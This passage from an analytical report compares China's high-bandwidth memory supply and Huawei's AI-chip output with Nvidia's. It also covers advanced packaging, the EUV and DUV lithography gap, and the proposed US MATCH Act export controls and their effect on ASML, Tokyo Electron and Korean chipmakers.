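By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to a factor of 11, because CXMT and XMC have more wafers and better yields. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to a factor of about 9, so the total gap is still a factor of about 100. If that advantage had stayed at 2.7, the total gap would have fallen to about 30. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

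Much depends on how much HBM Nvidia's next chips use. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 256 gigabytes, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If Nvidia doubled the memory without changing the processor, the chip's computing power per gigabyte would halve, and the same supply of HBM would be enough for fewer chips.

Huawei could also put less memory beside each processor, but it would then need more processor dies. Its output might be limited by how many dies SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, can produce, rather than by memory.

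For applications limited by memory bandwidth, the companies should be compared by the total bandwidth of the chips they ship, not by arithmetic speed. By that measure, the gap falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. That is still a wide gap, but much better for Huawei.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies together begin processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect a total of 1.4 million a month. Even with 2 million, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or roughly 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. This calculation is rough and relies on guesses about a Huawei chip whose specifications are not yet public.

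### Why forecasts differ

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) that a lack of HBM would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited HBM.

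That forecast is far below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, but the two have roughly similar figures for Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 million stacks from CXMT and XMC for all customers, if one package in five fails. The gap in chips comes mostly from the other sources of memory. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling, expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and did not think lower-bandwidth memory was a serious option. In Epoch AI's estimate, those three sources supply the memory for 84% of Huawei's chips.

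Grunewald and Akula were much more optimistic about domestic supply. In February 2026 they estimated in AI Frontiers that China would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for 600,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield. The arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million stacks divided by eight, times 0.7, is about 610,000 chips. Seven million single dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 chips.

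If the estimate counts stacks, it is more than four times what Epoch AI's figures imply. Grunewald and Akula do not show how they reached it, but timing could explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's estimate would have been about 6 million stacks without the adjustments that cut it to a quarter of that. A forecaster who assumes CXMT runs all year at the rate it reaches in December will get a similar number.

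The South Korean outlet Digital Today reports that CXMT will switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2026. This is a plan, and it is a poor guide to how much working HBM CXMT will make while three-quarters of the stacks fail.

Recent news fits the lower forecasts better. In October, Reuters reported that Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cited a report that Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM.

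### Using slower memory

The Ascend 950PR is Huawei's main AI chip made without HBM. It has the same processor dies as the 950DT, but its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. The older 910C has twice the 950PR's bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, because a purported picture of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

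CXMT is much stronger in LPDDR memory. According to China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026), a flagship smartphone already uses its LPDDR6, one of the first commercial uses of that generation. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but Epoch AI also judges that CXMT made enough LPDDR in early 2026 for hundreds of thousands of 950PRs.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so it does much more arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a 2,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes at least 120 milliseconds on the 950PR and reading the parameters takes only 19, so faster memory would make little difference.

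Bandwidth becomes the limit when the model writes its answer, one token at a time. For a single user, the 950PR could produce at most 53 tokens per second and the 950DT 133. An AI company can use 950PRs for prompts and save its HBM chips for answers, but it still needs HBM chips. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not suggest that it will rely on slower memory again. Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change those plans.

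Huawei is also working on a different kind of HBM, a custom design with 4,096 data wires and five bonded layers that it will present in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that its data connections are twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. The design has four times as many wires as HBM3E, so it could match HBM3E's bandwidth with each wire running at a quarter of the speed.

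Low yields are a problem for this design because Huawei bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up, so it can't set aside bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer are good, only 59% of five-layer stacks will consist entirely of good dies. Spare circuits could make some of the other stacks usable. Huawei has so far announced only a research paper, which does not show that it can make the memory in volume.

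### Imported equipment

CXMT's factories rely on lithography machines from ASML and other equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. The company bought years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to join the US Entity List. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, this stock will run out after 2026 or 2027, and CXMT will then have trouble expanding production and moving to newer generations. Yet Epoch AI's model uses a wafer forecast in which CXMT nearly doubles its HBM capacity during 2028. CXMT could do so only if it kept importing tools or found Chinese replacements.

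Some restricted tools matter more than others. CXMT cannot freely buy the newest stacking machines from the Korean firm Hanmi, but Patel and colleagues think it can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. Equipment for through-silicon vias is harder to replace. CXMT can still buy Japanese etching tools, but the tools that line the vias and fill them with copper are controlled, according to Epoch AI.

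Chinese toolmakers are trying to fill the gaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, China should be able to make HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027, but assembly could limit supply even if CXMT has enough good memory dies.

### Have the controls helped CXMT?

A common objection to export controls is that they push a country to make for itself what it can no longer buy. CXMT's HBM business partly supports this. Chinese chip designers would still prefer foreign HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and CXMT could earn more by making ordinary DRAM. Without the controls, it would have had trouble finding customers for expensive HBM3E that performs like an older generation. The shortage gives it buyers, whose feedback will help it improve.

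China was building a memory industry long before the controls took effect in December 2024. Hefei began backing CXMT in 2016, and a national chip fund started in May 2024 has invested $2 billion in the company. Reuters reports that CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, though that work may partly have been a response to the threat of controls.

The controls also slow CXMT by limiting its access to equipment. Meanwhile, SK Hynix and Samsung have kept improving, and Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 in July 2026. China's negotiators seem to regard the controls as harmful. Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 trade talks, the negotiators asked Washington to relax the restrictions on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

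So far, China has lost much more HBM from foreign suppliers than it has gained from domestic production. Chinese companies obtained 7 million stacks from Samsung in the last month before the controls took effect, more than four times what Epoch AI's figures imply for Chinese production in all of 2026. The objection may be stronger later in the decade if CXMT improves its yield. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT could make nearly three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

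## Can China replace packaging and lithography more easily than memory?

China can replace foreign packaging more easily than foreign memory, because it already has large packaging companies and can still import most of the machines they need. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, is the hardest of the three to replace. China instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, most of them from the Dutch company ASML. The US Congress is considering a bill that would cut off China's supply of new DUV machines.

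### China's packaging firms

Chip companies have outsourced assembly and packaging to Chinese firms for decades, giving the best-known ones, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, experience and scale. Much of that work is simpler than TSMC's CoWoS. TSMC cannot package chips for Huawei, so Huawei's output gives a rough idea of what China can do in advanced packaging.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Each has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks. The dies and stacks together cover at least 2,100 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for at most 33 packages. If one package in five failed, Huawei needed at least 23,000 interposer wafers, or about 1,900 a month over a year. Gaps between the dies and losses at the wafer's edge might double that, but it would still be about 3% of the 130,000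 wafers a month reported for TSMC at the end of 2026. China has shown that it can do this kind of packaging, though at a small fraction of TSMC's volume.

Epoch AI assumed that 20% of Huawei's packages fail, and AI Frontiers assumed 30%. TSMC reportedly loses less than 2%. Failed packages matter to China mainly because they waste scarce memory. If Huawei's packaging yield rose from 80% to 98%, it could make over 20% more chips from the same number of HBM stacks.

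China also has experience with hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the country's main producer of flash memory, makes memory cells on one wafer and control circuits on another, then bonds the two. Epoch AI cautions that processors are much harder to bond than flash memory, which runs cooler and can tolerate more defects.

### Which stacking machines China can buy

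Epoch AI lists the equipment needed to stack dies and whether US export controls cover it:

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export control? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Lining vias and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
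| Fixing wafers to carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding individual dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

All the bonding machines, and most of the machines that polish the copper surfaces flat beforehand, are outside the controls. The main restrictions are on vias, which matter more as a stack grows. Most signals between two dies can cross directly where the faces meet, but when a third die is added, some have to pass through the middle one.

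Chinese companies seem to be buying more of these machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in machines for bonding individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi's total orders that quarter more than doubled from a year earlier to a record €250 million, and orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled again in early 2026. The sales share covers all of Besi's products and the orders come from all its customers, so neither figure shows how many hybrid bonders went to China. EV Group, whose machines matter more to Huawei's plans, is private and doesn't publish its sales.

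Chinese toolmakers are working on substitutes. Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the leading Chinese maker of polishing machines.

### More silicon in each package

Packaging is also Huawei's main way around its lack of advanced lithography. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its AI chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Over the same period, Epoch AI expects SMIC, Huawei's foundry, to fit only about 20% more transistors into each square millimetre.

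If performance were proportional to the number of transistors, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much processor silicon in each package, or roughly 2,700 square millimetres compared with 800 in the 950. That is more than three reticle-sized dies. A better design or faster clock would reduce the area needed, but Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more of them.

Each extra die or memory stack is another part that can fail during assembly. Nvidia is also using larger packages, and its processor dies come from more advanced TSMC processes.

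### Stacking processors

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack processor dies with hybrid bonding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same footprint. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Its first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Epoch AI expects such a chip to be less efficient and more expensive than one made on a true 1.4-nanometre process.

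A phone chip is much easier to fold than an AI chip. It draws perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an Ascend, so the stack is easier to cool. It is also smaller, and small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area in square millimetres.

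Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of the dies are good. That implies about one defect for every 384 square millimetres. The table applies the same rate to larger dies:

| Die area | Good dies | Good pairs, if nobody tests the dies before bonding |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (as in the Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% |

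At a stack yield of 1.6%, Huawei would have to bond more than 60 pairs of the largest dies to get one good stack, before counting bonding failures.

That is close to a worst case. If Huawei cut up the wafers first, tested the dies and bonded only good ones, 12% of the 800-square-millimetre dies could end up in good pairs. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mostly on bonding whole wafers, which rules out this kind of sorting. Huawei could instead use several smaller stacks side by side, or design the chip to work with its faulty sections switched off. SMIC's defect rate may also fall before 2030. The plan might therefore still work, but success with phone chips would be weak evidence about the yield of large AI chips.

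Nvidia is likely to stack processors sooner. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly have stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for Huawei's unfolded 2028 Ascend. Folding the whole Ascend die would raise its density to only about 274 million on the same SMIC process.

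Huawei also hopes to place memory directly on top of the processor. The memory now connects along the processor's edges. Doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so larger processors have less room for memory connections relative to their computing power. Connections across the whole surface would solve this problem. Huawei would still need DRAM dies to stack, so better packaging would help it use memory more effectively but would not make up for CXMT's shortfall.

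### What EUV machines do

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest repeating lines it can print in one exposure have a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about 0.25 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus.

The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, to reach a numerical aperture of 1.35. Their resolution limit is about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, giving a limit of about 10 nanometres. Actual production stays somewhat above both limits.

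Chipmakers without EUV can print finer lines through multi-patterning, which builds up one layer of the circuit in several passes. Two passes can halve the spacing and four can halve it again. But each pass adds processing steps and must line up with the others to within a few nanometres, so production is slower and more dies have defects. A factory that needs several exposures for each layer also needs more lithography machines to produce the same number of wafers.

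SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre this way, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC therefore needs about 800 square millimetres for a circuit that TSMC can fit into 400. At the defect rate used above, the larger area alone would cut the yield from 35% to 12%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to improve but to stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030.

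### Why EUV is hard to replace

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each one fires a powerful laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin per second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses to focus it. A rival would have to master the light source, the mirrors and the moving parts, and make them all run together reliably all day.

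China stockpiled millions of HBM stacks, but it could not stockpile EUV machines because ASML has never sold it one. A smuggled machine would also be of limited use, since it is the size of a bus and needs specialists to install and maintain it.

China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

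ASML's history supports the later date. It delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin volume production with the technology until about 2019. China can move faster by copying a design known to work, but a prototype that makes a few chips would still be far from a machine a factory can rely on.

### How much memory depends on lithography

DRAM depends less on EUV than processors do. Most of a DRAM die is one small cell repeated billions of times, and such regular patterns suit multi-patterning. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron now use EUV for some layers of their newer DRAM, but Micron made its HBM3E without it. CXMT's trouble with HBM3E therefore can't be due only to a lack of EUV. The company's low yields and inexperience with stacking are more immediate problems.

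CXMT depends on ASML's immersion DUV machines. Without EUV, it needs more exposures as its DRAM cells shrink, so it needs more DUV machines both to expand output and to move to newer generations. A ban on new machines would restrict China's future supply of HBM as well as processors.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering such a ban in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, had these main terms:

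- No company could sell immersion DUV machines to China, whatever their performance. The same would apply to tools that etch vias or deposit material in them, including Tokyo Electron's.
- CXMT, SMIC, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, would face a wider ban covering almost any product made with US technology, and the servicing of machines they already own.
- The Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. The United States would then impose the controls itself, through rules like the one it uses for HBM.
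- Factories already in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban if their owners were foreign.
- The law would expire after five years.

The bill could also affect hybrid bonding. It covers equipment that US officials judge no Chinese company can make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and Besi's machines might qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment has dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool, but that the core proposals remain.

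The servicing terms may matter more than the sales terms, because China already owns many DUV machines. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, both keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, and some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those staff.

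ChinaTalk is more sceptical. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be a greater problem, especially the lasers that produce the light. These come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacements, and unauthorised dealers already sell many other parts. According to ChinaTalk, China is close to replacing foreign etching and deposition tools, but not lithography machines. If China's ASML machines stopped working, it might be unable to make advanced chips for several years.

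Negotiators have since softened the servicing terms, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The effect would depend on how often Washington gave permission.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, but the act's inclusion is still not certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the proposal too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027.

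If the act became law at the end of December with its original deadlines, allies would have until late May 2027 to comply, or late August with the extension. That would give Chinese companies at least five months to buy more machines, though ASML can't deliver them nearly as quickly as Samsung shipped HBM before the 2024 controls.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act because it wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies can export, and its trade minister planned to lobby against the act in Washington. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, and China accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue. ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines, according to the Chinese outlet 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument,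 but it has some force for DUV, where Chinese chipmakers would lose their main alternative to domestic machines. It has less force for EUV because they already cannot buy those machines.

Japan has similar commercial interests at stake. The act would restrict Tokyo Electron's sales of via-etching tools, which the 2024 rules did not restrict, and almost all its sales to CXMT. Nikon, the only other maker of immersion DUV machines outside China, could also lose sales.

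The MATCH Act could hurt or help South Korea's chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have memory factories in China that need foreign equipment, and the act's exemption for existing foreign-owned plants would protect them only if it also covered expansions and upgrades. The Korean journalist 고 (2026) writes in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that the terms of the exemption will be decisive, but that the two companies could benefit in the long run if the act slows CXMT and YMTC.
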